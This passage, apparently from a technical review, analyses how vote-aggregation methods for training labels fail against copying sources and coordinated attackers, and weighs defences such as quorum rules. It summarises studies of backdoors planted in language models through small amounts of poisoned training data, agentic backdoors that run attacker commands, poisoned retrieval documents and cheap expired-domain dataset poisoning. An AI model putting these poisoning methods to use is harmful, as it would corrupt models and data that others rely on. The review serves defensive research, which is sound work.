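The calculation requires knowing which shared values are false, which the defender is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues' algorithm, AccuCopy, therefore works in repeated rounds, as EM does. Each round estimates which sources copy from which, then the probability of each value, then each source's reliability. In the example of the capitals, three sources that copy among themselves name New York City as the capital of New York. After the first round, the algorithm gives that answer a probability of 0.84 and Albany 0.07. Because the same sources also share other unlikely answers, the algorithm then gives their votes less weight, and Albany's probability rises to 0.77 in the second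 round and 0.94 in the fifth.

Dong and colleagues stress that the algorithm must account for copying from the first round. If it starts by treating a value that many copiers repeat as true, the copiers seem to share only true values, and the evidence of copying disappears. The estimates can also alternate between two solutions without settling.

Copy detection is harder to apply to training labels. Sharing a wrong label with a copier of reliability 0.9 gives a ratio of 72 if there are ten classes, but only 8 for a yes/no question. Errors are also rarely spread evenly over the wrong classes, so independent annotators who all mistake the same wolf for a husky may look like copiers. This confusion does little harm to a base set, because the defender should discount the votes in either case. It is more serious when every source repeats the same error, because there is then no disagreement to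 indicate that the shared value is false.

### Precision on real data

Researchers have measured how much copying matters by comparing methods on data from real websites. Dong and colleagues collected author lists for 1,263 computer-science books from 877 online bookshops and checked the results for 100 books against their covers. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) used 2011 data from 55 stock-price sites and 38 flight-information sites.

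| Data | Simple vote | Best method that ignores copying | AccuCopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 71% | 79% | 87% |
| Flights, one day | 86.4% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| Flights, average over a month | 88.7% | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| Stocks, one day | 90.8% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Stocks, average over a month | 92.2% | 94.1% | 88.4% |

In the flight data, Li and colleagues found five groups of sites that shared information, and several groups were inaccurate. Four sites that showed the same data were right only 53% of the time. Keeping one site per group raised the precision of a simple vote from 86.4% to 92.7%, which removed almost half the errors.

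When sources copy or share errors, methods that estimate reliability from agreement can do worse than a simple vote, because they rate the copiers as reliable and the sources that disagree with them as unreliable. TruthFinder got 79.3% of the flight values right when it estimated reliability from agreement, and 95.7% when it was given reliabilities measured on a sample of known answers. Most of its errors therefore came from the estimation step, which the search for a base set would also depend on.

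AccuCopy did best on the flight data, but on the stock data it did worse than a simple vote. It treated numbers that differed slightly from the true value as false, so accurate sites with similar rounding looked like copiers. A defender who corrects for copying can lose precision if the detector wrongly flags too many sources as copiers.

Selecting only items with strong agreement improved accuracy, but not enough for a base set. More than half the stock sites gave the same value on 73% of items, and 98% of those values were right. For flights, the figures were 82% and 88%. A set of 1,000 items selected this way would contain about 20 errors for stocks and 120 for flights. Li and colleagues also examined 20 of AccuCopy's errors on flights and found seven in which more than half the sites gave the wrong value. If that small sample is typical, a majority of sites were wrong on about 2% of all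 flight items.

The gold labels in these tests have weaknesses too. The flight labels came from the airlines' websites, but the stock labels came from a vote among five popular financial sites, so agreement partly decided what counted as true. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, note that gold labels generally cover less than 10% of the data and consider such samples too small for a systematic comparison. They tested 12 algorithms and found that none was consistently the best.

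Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026), in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, gave the conflicting values to a language model and asked it to choose. They mainly used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by then. The table shows precision, with recall (the share of true values found) in brackets.

| Data | Majority vote | Most precise classic method | GPT-4o-mini |
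|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 74% (47%) | 86% (15%) | 76% (81%) |
| Film directors | 77% (47%) | 88% (25%) | 77% (87%) |
| Flights | 73% (85%) | 78% (87%) | 87% (95%) |

The language model found more true values than the two classic methods in the table, but it was the most precise only on flights. That result did not come mainly from remembered timetables, since replacing the flight numbers with neutral codes changed the model's scores only slightly. On books and films, DART, another classic method, found about as many true values as the language model, with lower precision. The most precise classic method weights votes by estimated reliability, as CRH does. It gives up most of the true values for greater precision, which is the trade a base set calls for, but about one in seven or eight of the values it chose on books and films was still wrong.

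These figures cannot be compared with the earlier ones because Kucuk and colleagues scored each author separately and did not test AccuCopy. Also, many of the language model's errors on flights were small differences in departure or arrival times, whereas Li and colleagues accepted differences of up to ten minutes.

### Modelling the shared cause

Copy detection compares sources two at a time. A bias that affects many sources to different degrees, such as a preference for long answers, requires a model of the bias itself. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) assume that each language-model judge responds to both an answer's true quality and one or more hidden factors, which they call confounders.

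Their method analyses how the judges' scores vary together to separate links between particular judges from influences that affect many judges. One version, CARE-SVD, assumes that the strongest shared influence is quality and weights the judges accordingly. Another, CARE-Tensor, sorts the judges into three groups that are approximately independent once quality and the confounder are fixed. It then estimates how judges respond to each combination of quality and confounder from the averages of products across the three groups, much as the general Dawid-Skene model uses triples of sources.

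Zhao and colleagues tested the method with 11 to 20 fairly small models as judges. On each of six tasks with numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the lowest error, up to 26.8% below that of majority vote. The next table shows accuracy on six tasks with two possible answers.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
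| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat majority vote and Dawid-Skene on every task, and removed between a tenth and a half of majority vote's errors. On the two PKU tasks, Dawid-Skene was 15 points worse than majority vote. Dawid-Skene has only one hidden variable to explain why judges agree, so it may have treated a shared bias as the true answer.

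Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as other ways of combining votes, but did not test this claim. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that modelling the bias can recover a useful part of the loss. However, at least 18% of answers were still wrong on every task, which is far from the precision a base set needs. These error rates cover all items, and the most certain answers would probably be more accurate.

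CARE also needs an assumption to tell quality from bias. The default is that quality causes the strongest variation common to all judges. If most judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, the method will reward length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this assumption is doubtful. Even with the right factor identified, the method can correct a bias only if the bias leaves some trace in the pattern of scores, for instance because some judges are more susceptible than others. The five sources that all call the wolf a husky leave no such trace, because their votes are the same as they would be for a real husky.

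## Can honest sources be told from coordinated attackers?

The Dawid-Skene method judges sources by how they agree with each other. Honest people who all mistake a wolf for a husky agree by accident, but attackers can choose when to agree. A small group of attackers can therefore make the method rate its members as the best sources available.

### How three sources can overrule six

Suppose six honest sources vote yes or no with a reliability of 0.7 and err independently. Three colluding sources always cast the same vote, which is unrelated to the truth. Yes and no are equally common. The Dawid-Skene method looks for the hidden answers that best explain the votes. Candidates include the true answers and the trio's votes.

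One way to compare the two is to count the bits (yes/no choices) needed to record the votes on one item. Nine unrelated votes take 9 bits. If the hidden answer is the trio's vote, one bit records both the answer and the trio's three votes. The six honest votes then look like coin flips and take 6 bits, for a total of 7 bits, 2 fewer than before.

If the hidden answer is the truth, the model treats the trio's votes as three separate coin flips, because it assumes that sources err independently. The truth links the honest votes only weakly, so they take 5.79 bits instead of 6. Each bit saved doubles the likelihood of the votes on that item. After 100 items, the votes are about 10⁵⁴ times as likely under the trio's version as under the true one.

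EM reaches the wrong version quickly when it starts from a majority vote. The table gives its estimates for a large number of items.

| | Each of the trio | Each honest source |
|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| First estimate, from majority vote | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Second estimate | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Third estimate | 0.999 | 0.50 |

In this example, majority vote gets 70% of the answers right, and a majority vote among the six honest sources alone would get 84%. The Dawid-Skene method gets 50%, because it always gives the trio's answer. It also assigns near certainty to every label, so a defender who kept only labels with log-odds above 9.9, the threshold for a base set of 1,000, would keep all of them, and half would be wrong.

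The truth would explain the votes better than the trio does only if there were at least 25 honest sources with a reliability of 0.7, or at least six with a reliability of 0.9.

Requiring all nine sources to agree is safer in this case. One in 162 unanimous labels is wrong, the same rate as for the six honest sources alone, though half as many items qualify. But if the trio always voted for the wrong answer, all nine sources would agree only on the 0.07% of items that all six honest sources got wrong, so every unanimous label would be wrong.

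### Attackers with better ratings than honest workers

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, measured how much attackers can distort the results of two truth discovery methods, CRH and GTM. In one of their datasets, 38 workers rated 700 short texts for emotion on a scale from −100 to 100. When 10% of the workers were malicious, CRH's results for the targeted texts moved by a mean squared distance of 93.69, which is a root-mean-square shift of nearly 10 points on the scale.

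Each text had ten honest ratings, so this attack added only one malicious rating per targeted text. In a plain average of eleven ratings, one rating 100 points away from the rest moves the result by about 9 points. CRH's reliability weights therefore seem to have done little or nothing to protect the targeted texts. With 20% malicious workers, both methods rated the attackers as more reliable than the normal workers. Honest workers were in the majority on every targeted item in these tests.

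Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first sorts the ratings of an item, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of these averages. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. Both reduced the error. The second reduced it more, but it can only be used if the number of attackers is known. On a dataset of temperature forecasts with 30% malicious workers, the first defence still left a mean squared error of 14.57, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of nearly 4 degrees.

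### Using the honest majority

The example with the trio fails the four-source test for independence. Two members of the trio have a rescaled agreement rate (2a − 1) of 1, and two honest sources have a rate of 0.16, so the product is 0.16. Pairing each of these trio members with an honest source instead gives a product of zero. The mismatch proves that some sources depend on each other, but not which ones.

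Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, resolve this by assuming that most sources are honest. They add a term for dependence to the product rule, which in the notation used here becomes

2aⱼₖ − 1 = sⱼsₖ + 4cⱼₖ,

where cⱼₖ is the covariance between the two sources' chances of error across items. If a source has the same chance of error on every item, its covariance with every other source is zero. Colluding sources can have any covariances with each other.

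These equations have too many unknowns to solve without a further assumption. Ten sources form 45 pairs, which give 45 equations with 55 unknowns (45 covariances and ten reliabilities). Kleindessner and Awasthi therefore require at least n/2 + 2 of the n sources to be honest, meaning better than chance and equally accurate on every item. The defender does not need to know which sources are honest.

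With ten sources, the condition requires seven honest ones. Any two groups of seven among ten sources share at least four members, and three honest sources are enough to determine each other's reliabilities. Therefore, at most one solution can satisfy the condition.

The algorithm tries many sets of three sources. It assumes each set is honest, computes the resulting reliabilities and covariances, and looks for a solution in which enough sources have covariances near zero. Suppose we add a seventh honest source to the example. If the algorithm starts from three honest sources, it finds a reliability of 0.7 for each of them and 0.5 for the coordinated trio. Only the covariances within the trio are nonzero, so the seven honest sources pass.

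If the algorithm starts from the trio, it rates the trio as perfect and the honest sources as guessers. It then has to attribute the honest sources' agreement with each other to covariances of 0.04. Only three sources pass, so the algorithm rejects this solution. It doesn't need to try every set of three, since 35 random sets give a 99% chance of success.

As the number of items grows, the estimated error rates approach the true ones. Kleindessner and Awasthi say the method tolerates attackers making up almost half of the sources, which is accurate when there are many sources. It tolerates up to 48 colluding sources out of 100, but only three out of ten and one out of six.

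The theorem's guarantee also improves slowly with more data. The error in the estimated reliabilities is at most a constant times the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates. For ten sources that all vote on 50,000 items, that fourth root is about 0.31, and halving it would take 256 times as many items. A base set needs reliabilities accurate to a few hundredths, so the theorem does not guarantee enough precision, although the algorithm may do much better in practice.

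The assumption about honest sources is a bigger obstacle. Unequal item difficulty alone makes honest sources' covariances nonzero. A panel like Kohli's nine language models would fail the condition even without attackers, because honest models that share errors look much like colluding ones.

### When sources have few items in common

Kleindessner and Awasthi's analysis best suits sources that have all voted on the same items, but on the web and on crowdsourcing platforms, many pairs of sources have no items in common. Ma and Olshevsky's *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) develops a method for this case.

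They start from the same square table of pairwise values as the spectral methods. If all sources are honest, this table has rank one because the list of s values generates every entry. Here, some entries are missing, and attackers can make every entry in their own rows and columns arbitrary.

Given an estimate of sⱼ for each partner j of source i, the method can divide each entry by that estimate to get a value for sᵢ. Honest partners would give similar values, but a single attacker could distort the average without limit. The method therefore discards the F highest and F lowest values, where F is the largest number of attackers among any source's partners. It averages the rest and repeats this for every source until the estimates settle. Since at most F values come from attackers, any attacker's value that remains lies between values from honest partners.

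Whether this works depends on which sources overlap. The table forms a graph with a point for each row and column and a line for each known entry. Ma and Olshevsky call the graph r-robust if, for any two separate groups of points, at least one contains a point with r or more lines leading out of its group. They prove that the method recovers the honest sources' values if and only if the graph is (2F + 1)-robust.

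The number is 2F + 1 because the filter can discard up to 2F values at each point. If no point in either of two groups had more than 2F lines leading out of its group, the filter might discard every outside value, and the two groups could then reach incompatible estimates. A point with one more line would still receive some outside information.

Even complete overlap allows fewer attackers than Kleindessner and Awasthi's condition does. If you split the rows and columns into two halves, each point has at most about n/2 lines to the other half. The graph therefore cannot be much more than n/2-robust, so F can be at most about a quarter of n.

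| Sources, all overlapping | Attackers allowed by Kleindessner and Awasthi | Attackers allowed by Ma and Olshevsky |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | at most 1 |
| 10 | 3 | at most 2 |
| 20 | 8 | at most 4 |
| 100 | 48 | at most 24 |

With sparse random overlaps, the guarantee fails for any fixed share of attackers once there are enough sources, because some honest source will have too many attackers among its few partners. But the share the method can tolerate shrinks very slowly. Ma and Olshevsky calculate that it would still be about 16% with ten billion sources.

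Their method did better in experiments than the theorem suggests. They added corrupted workers to 17 real crowdsourcing datasets and compared it with a dozen other methods. It was the best on all but one dataset, where the normal workers themselves seemed unreliable. On five large datasets, it was the only method that could cope when around half the workers were corrupted.

These results are for attackers placed at random, whereas the theorem covers the worst possible placement. In simulations, attackers did the most damage when they acted together and held central positions in the graph. When there were no attackers, other methods sometimes did better, so a defender may lose some accuracy by using this one.

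### When there are more than two answers

Both methods give each source a single reliability, but *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses a full confusion matrix for each source. For K classes, K² numbers describe each honest source, and the agreement rate of two honest sources is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. If there are more than K² honest sources, the agreement rates of any one of them are therefore a weighted combination of the others' rates. Attackers' agreement rates with each other need not follow this pattern.

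The method uses this difference to divide the sources into two groups. It requires more than K² honest sources, where K is the number of classes: at least five for a yes/no question, ten for three classes and 101 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Few projects could collect votes from 101 honest annotators. A defender could instead ask the sources whether the existing label is correct, which is a yes/no question.

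The division does not show which group is honest. To tell, Traganitis and Giannakis need to know either that most sources are honest or that one particular annotator is trustworthy. With one trusted annotator, the honest sources can in principle be a minority.

They tested the method on simulated data with 60 annotators, 5,000 items and three classes. Each annotator labeled about a fifth of the items. The attackers all gave the same wrong answer on half the items and the correct answer on the rest. As the share of attackers grew, the accuracy of the Dawid-Skene method quickly fell to 0.5. That is also the attackers' accuracy, so the method had probably adopted their answers, as it did the trio's in the example.

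Majority vote and Ma and Olshevsky's method declined more gradually. Traganitis and Giannakis's method held up best until half the annotators were attackers, and the version with one trusted annotator outperformed the other methods at most proportions of attackers. The results on six real datasets were similar, except that accuracy dropped on some of them when only 10% of the annotators were attackers.

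The Dawid-Skene method was more accurate against attackers who made ordinary, independent errors on the items they did not target. It stayed accurate until attackers made up about 20% of the annotators. But Traganitis and Giannakis's method had trouble detecting these attackers. When the attackers corrupted only a small share of the items, it put all the annotators into one group and found no attackers.

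### Why votes cannot identify an honest minority

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) use a symmetry argument in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* to prove that better algorithms cannot remove the need for outside information. In their setting, which resembles the search for a base set, raters judge the quality of many items and a manager wants to select the good ones.

Suppose 40 honest sources judge 1,000 samples, of which 100 are clean. The honest sources usually approve the clean samples and reject the others. An attacker controls another 40 sources and randomly renumbers the samples from 1 to 1,000. The attacker's sources have the same error rates as the honest ones, but they judge each sample as if it were the one that originally had its new number. They therefore also approve about 100 samples, most of them not clean.

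The two groups now have the same internal agreement rates and the same pattern of errors. Swapping the groups and reversing the shuffle would leave the table of votes equally probable. A method that uses only the votes therefore cannot tell which group is honest, even with votes on more samples.

If a fraction α of the sources are honest, there can be up to 1/α groups of equal size, each with its own version of the truth. With 20% honest sources, there could be five such groups, and picking one at random would find the honest group one time in five. Assuming that sources are better than chance rules out the mirror solution, but it does not identify the honest group, because the members of every group look better than chance when judged by their own group's version of the truth.

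Kleindessner and Awasthi find a similar limit by constructing a case in which exactly half the sources are honest and the equations have two solutions. In one solution, one half of the sources is honest and accurate, and the other half is dependent and less accurate. In the other solution, the halves swap roles. Every source is better than chance in both solutions.

When most sources are honest, there are too few attackers to imitate the honest group at its full size. A method can then choose the largest consistent group, but only because the defender has assumed this group is honest.

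The argument applies only to methods that use nothing but votes. A defender who also examines some of the samples can distinguish honest sources from attackers, and Steinhardt and colleagues' own algorithm relies on a small number of such trusted ratings.

### Samples with few honest votes

Honest sources may outnumber attackers overall but not on every sample. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, prove that k attackers can make themselves indistinguishable from k honest workers, even if the honest workers never make a mistake. On some tasks, a method that ignores the workers' identities can then do no better than guessing. The number of tasks the attackers can affect depends on which honest workers labeled which tasks. If more than k honest workers who never make mistakes have labeled a task,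 they outvote the k attackers.

Suppose 30% of the sources in a large pool are attackers who always agree on the wrong answer, and the rest are honest with a reliability of 0.9. If each sample gets five votes from randomly drawn sources, attackers will have the majority on 16% of the samples. A randomly drawn vote is correct 63% of the time, so 6.5% of the unanimous labels are wrong. A base set of 1,000 labels would need 19 agreeing votes per sample to have a 95% chance of being entirely correct. Only about 1.5 samples in 10,000 would get 19 correct votes in a row.

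Collecting more votes is therefore a poor substitute for identifying the attackers. Jagabathula and colleagues try to identify them by penalizing workers. On every task with conflicting labels, one version of their algorithm divides one penalty point among the workers who voted yes and another among those who voted no, so a worker in a small minority receives a large penalty.

A coordinated group can avoid large penalties because no member is ever the only source giving an answer. In the example with six honest sources and three coordinated attackers, each attacker would receive an average penalty of 0.175 per item and each honest source 0.226, so the algorithm would rate the attackers as more trustworthy.

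Jagabathula and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated attackers can defeat this version. A second version gives each whole point to one worker and spreads the points as evenly as possible across workers. They prove that this limits the damage to within a constant factor of the unavoidable minimum if honest workers are either perfect or guess at random. On five real datasets, removing up to ten suspicious workers improved the accuracy of standard methods by 9.8% on average. Both versions assume that most workers are honest.

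### Honest judges with poisoned evidence

Attackers may not need to control any of the voters if all the voters rely on the same evidence. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, studied language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. One part of their defence asks three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) for an answer and checks whether the answers agree. They tested it on 100 questions with five documents each, varying how many of the five were poisoned. The poisoned documents had already passed an earlier filter meant to remove them.

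| Poisoned documents out of 5 | Questions answered as the attacker wanted | Average agreement in the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The panel agreed slightly more when all the evidence was false than when none of it was. It agreed less when the evidence was mixed, but not by much. With four poisoned documents out of five, the attacker's answer won on 81% of questions, while agreement was only 0.10 lower than with clean evidence. A rule that accepts answers with high agreement would therefore have accepted many wrong ones.

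These figures come from a single run for each row, and the models were answering questions rather than labeling training data. But annotators, whether people or models, could fail in the same way if they look up answers in the same reference. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that models from different vendors do not make independent errors if they all read the same documents. They consider it more principled to derive an answer from each document separately and then combine the answers. The defender would still have to assume that most documents are honest.

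### Where an honest majority could come from

A defender can try to get an honest majority by recruiting from a population in which most people are honest, but this works better for large panels than for small ones. If 30% of the population are attackers, a random panel of ten has only a 65% chance of containing the seven honest sources that Kleindessner and Awasthi require. A random panel of 100 would almost certainly contain the 52 it would need.

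The calculation assumes that each source is a separate party. An attacker who can open accounts or register websites cheaply can create enough Sybil sources to outnumber the honest ones. Recruiting more sources from an open platform may then reduce the share that is honest.

Votes alone cannot show how many parties are behind a group of sources. Forty accounts that agree unusually often may belong to one attacker or to forty careful annotators among many careless ones. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) note in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* that Sybil detection in online social networks typically relies on other information, such as IP addresses and the connections between accounts. Some crowdsourcing methods use questions with known answers.

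The defender therefore has to justify the assumption of an honest majority with evidence other than the votes. This evidence could include contracts with annotators whose identities the defender has checked, or a platform that makes new accounts expensive. A high agreement rate doesn't support the assumption, because a successful group of attackers would produce one too.

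## Why can a highly rated source still supply poison?

Suppose the defender knows exactly how reliable each source is. One source has voted on 10,000 items. It vouched for ten poisoned samples and was right about the other 9,990, so its reliability is 99.9%. That figure is accurate, but it is an average over all the items, so it can be high even though the source is wrong about all ten that matter.

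The source's log-odds weight is 6.9, compared with 2.2 for an honest source with a reliability of 0.9, so on a poisoned item it outweighs three such honest sources that all vote correctly. The fewer items it poisons, the more its vote counts on each one. With 100 poisoned items in 10,000, it would outweigh two of these honest sources, and with a single poisoned item, it would outweigh four.

### Chosen errors and honest ones

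An honest source with a reliability of 99.9% would also get about ten items wrong. If an attacker works alone and picks its ten items at random, its votes look just like those of the honest source, and the Dawid-Skene model's probabilities remain correct on average. When the attacker disagrees with three honest sources, the model gives the attacker's answer a 58% chance of being right. A defender who requires log-odds of at least 9.9 would discard the item.

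Two such sources working together do much more damage. Suppose both label the same ten poisoned items as clean and are right about the rest of the 10,000 items. If they erred independently, they would both be wrong about one item in a million, but they are both wrong about one in a thousand. Their combined weight is 13.8, which clears the threshold even if one honest source disagrees. If the defender relies on their agreement and picks 1,000 of the items at random, the model predicts a 99.9% chance that all of them are clean, but the true chance is about 35%.

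These figures assume that the defender knows both attackers' true reliability. If EM estimates reliability from the votes of the two attackers and three honest sources, it will soon rate both attackers as perfect because they never disagree with each other. It then accepts all ten poisoned items as certain.

*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies this kind of attack on the Dawid-Skene method. Malicious workers who always contradict the others get a low rating and lose their influence. If they agree with the others on items where they can't change the result, they keep a high rating, which gives them more influence on the items where they can. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the attacker knows the method and every honest vote.

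Hiding how a platform combines votes may not protect it much. In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues let attackers choose which items to answer but did not tell them the platform's method. The attackers planned against a substitute method instead. On four real datasets, their attacks did substantially better than earlier ones that used the same number of votes. The Dawid-Skene model was one of the most effective substitutes.

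A defender could instead estimate each source's reliability separately for each topic. Suppose the 10,000 items fall into 100 topics of equal size. If all ten poisoned items are in one topic, the source's reliability there is only 90%, and it has no more weight than an ordinary honest source. If they are spread over ten topics, its reliability in each is 99%, and it still outweighs two honest sources. The defender would also have to estimate each source's reliability from only 100 votes per topic.

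### How few samples are enough

A very small amount of poison in the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

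The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If one source had supplied all the training text, its reliability, measured by volume, would have been 99.9998%. Its weight would have been 13.3, enough to outweigh six honest sources that were each 90% reliable.

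Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the number of poisoned samples needed. However, they tested only simple behaviours and did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

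Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour and included those later stages. They trained models to operate a computer through typed commands, and the backdoor was meant to make the models run a command the attacker chose. Only the text used in the first stage of training contained poison. When poison made up 0.1% of that text, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and on 10.5% of prompts with another.

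Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of poison with the weaker trigger. In single training runs, the attack worked on 20% of prompts when 0.1% of the text was poisoned, but on only 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text. So 250 documents are not enough for every purpose, but they conclude that filters would still need to catch nearly all the poison.

Larger models were more vulnerable in these tests. Graf and colleagues tested poison meant to make models favour one company over another, and found the opposite after fine-tuning the models on clean data. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the poison's original effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

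Later studies also disagree about whether the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs in which the number decided whether a backdoor took hold. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in random seed had almost the same training loss, but the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that the share mattered, with 2,000 poisoned samples in a set of 5,000 as effective as 4,000 in a set of 10,000.

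Adding clean data can even strengthen poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. Every request for these lists contained the name Michael. The resulting model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists, requested without that name, the model replied in German to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

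Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the clean lists what distinguishes the poisoned ones. When every request contains the name, nothing in the data indicates whether German goes with the name or with the task. A defender who tests a source by training a model on its data alone could therefore find nothing wrong, even though the same data would plant a backdoor when mixed with data from other sources.

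When poison is this rare, a random sample may be clean enough for a base set, though the defender usually does not know how rare the poison is. If 0.00016% of documents are poisoned, 1,000 documents picked at random have about a 99.8% chance of being entirely clean. Preferring highly rated sources could raise that chance only slightly, and could lower it a lot if attackers have built up good ratings.

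### A rule that ignores reputation

A quorum rule accepts an item only if a fixed number of sources vouch for it. Each source has one vote, so an attacker gains nothing from a good record. The defender does not need to estimate reliability but must assume a limit on the number of attackers.

Suppose there are n sources, at most f of them are attackers, and an item needs q votes to pass. If q is no larger than f, the attackers can pass any item by themselves. If q is larger than n − f, they can block every item by withholding their votes. So q must be larger than f but no larger than n − f, which is possible only if most sources are honest.

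In a hypothetical pool of ten sources, three are attackers and seven are honest. Each honest source has a 5% chance of misjudging an item, whether poisoned or clean, independently of the others. The attackers vouch for every poisoned item and reject every clean one.

| Votes required | Poisoned items that pass | Clean items that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 99.98% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 99.6% |
| 6 | 38 in 10,000 | 96% |
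| 7 | 2 in 10,000 | 70% |
| 8 | 6 in 1,000,000 | none |

With a quorum of seven, a poisoned item is accepted only if at least four honest sources make the same mistake. A clean item needs the votes of all seven honest sources, which it gets 70% of the time. If 5% of the candidates are poisoned, about 1.5 in 100,000 accepted items are poisoned, and a base set of 1,000 has a 98.5% chance of being entirely clean. A quorum of six would keep more of the clean items but lower the chance of an entirely clean base set to 81%.

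A quorum of eight lets the attackers block every clean item, because only seven sources are honest. The few items that do pass are all poisoned, though the defender would at least notice that almost nothing was getting through.

Reputation weights would do worse here than a quorum of seven. If each attacker has a reliability of 99.9%, the three have a combined weight of 20.7, slightly more than the seven honest sources' 20.6. With a threshold of 9.9, a poisoned item passes whenever two or more honest sources err. This happens 4.4% of the time, more than 200 times as often as a poisoned item passes under the quorum.

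How well the quorum works still depends on how accurate the honest sources are. If they err 10% of the time instead of 5%, 27 in 10,000 poisoned items pass instead of 2, and only 48% of clean items do. If the error rate stays at 5% but all seven also make the same mistake on 1 in 1,000 poisoned items, 12 in 10,000 poisoned items pass.

Clean-label poison would still pass any quorum of votes on labels. If the sources instead vote on whether someone has altered a picture, but notice only 14% of the altered ones, about 99% of the poisoned pictures would pass a quorum of seven.

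Adding sources helps if the share of attackers stays the same. With twenty sources, six of them attackers, and a quorum of twelve, about 3 in 100,000 poisoned items and 97% of clean ones pass. Both figures are better than with ten sources and a quorum of seven.

### Counting parties

The limit on attackers has to count the votes they control. In the example with ten sources, suppose attackers control four accounts, one more than the defender assumed, and the other six are honest. With a quorum of seven, the attackers can block every clean item, while 22 in 10,000 poisoned items still pass, so the whole base set would be poisoned. If one party controlled seven accounts, it could pass any item.

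These extra accounts are Sybil sources, and adding them can be cheap. Carlini and colleagues suggest a consensus rule for web data that requires a quorum of websites, but one party can own many websites. If a domain name costs $10 a year, that party can meet a quorum of seven for $70 a year. Raising the quorum to fourteen would only double the price, and far fewer genuine pictures would meet it.

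An attacker can also buy a site that already has a good record. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list can change the pictures that users download. Carlini and colleagues measured how much of each dataset an attacker could control this way.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share controlled for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
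|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 600 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 230,000 |

The last column is calculated from the size of each dataset. For less than $60 a year, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of every dataset examined. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken almost a year and some of the domains had already expired.

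Far fewer images can be enough to poison a model. In a local test, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, without changing any captions. The trained model then misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials. An attacker could have bought the domains those images came from for $1,000 in total.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used this attack on the two datasets they checked. After they reported the problem, six datasets began publishing hashes of their images so users could detect changes.

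Someone who buys a domain also inherits the reliability rating it had under its previous owner. A defender could avoid this by resetting a domain's rating when its owner changes. Carlini and colleagues used registration records to look for changes of ownership. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one domain that had been sold and whose pictures had changed noticeably, but the new owner was only serving advertisements.

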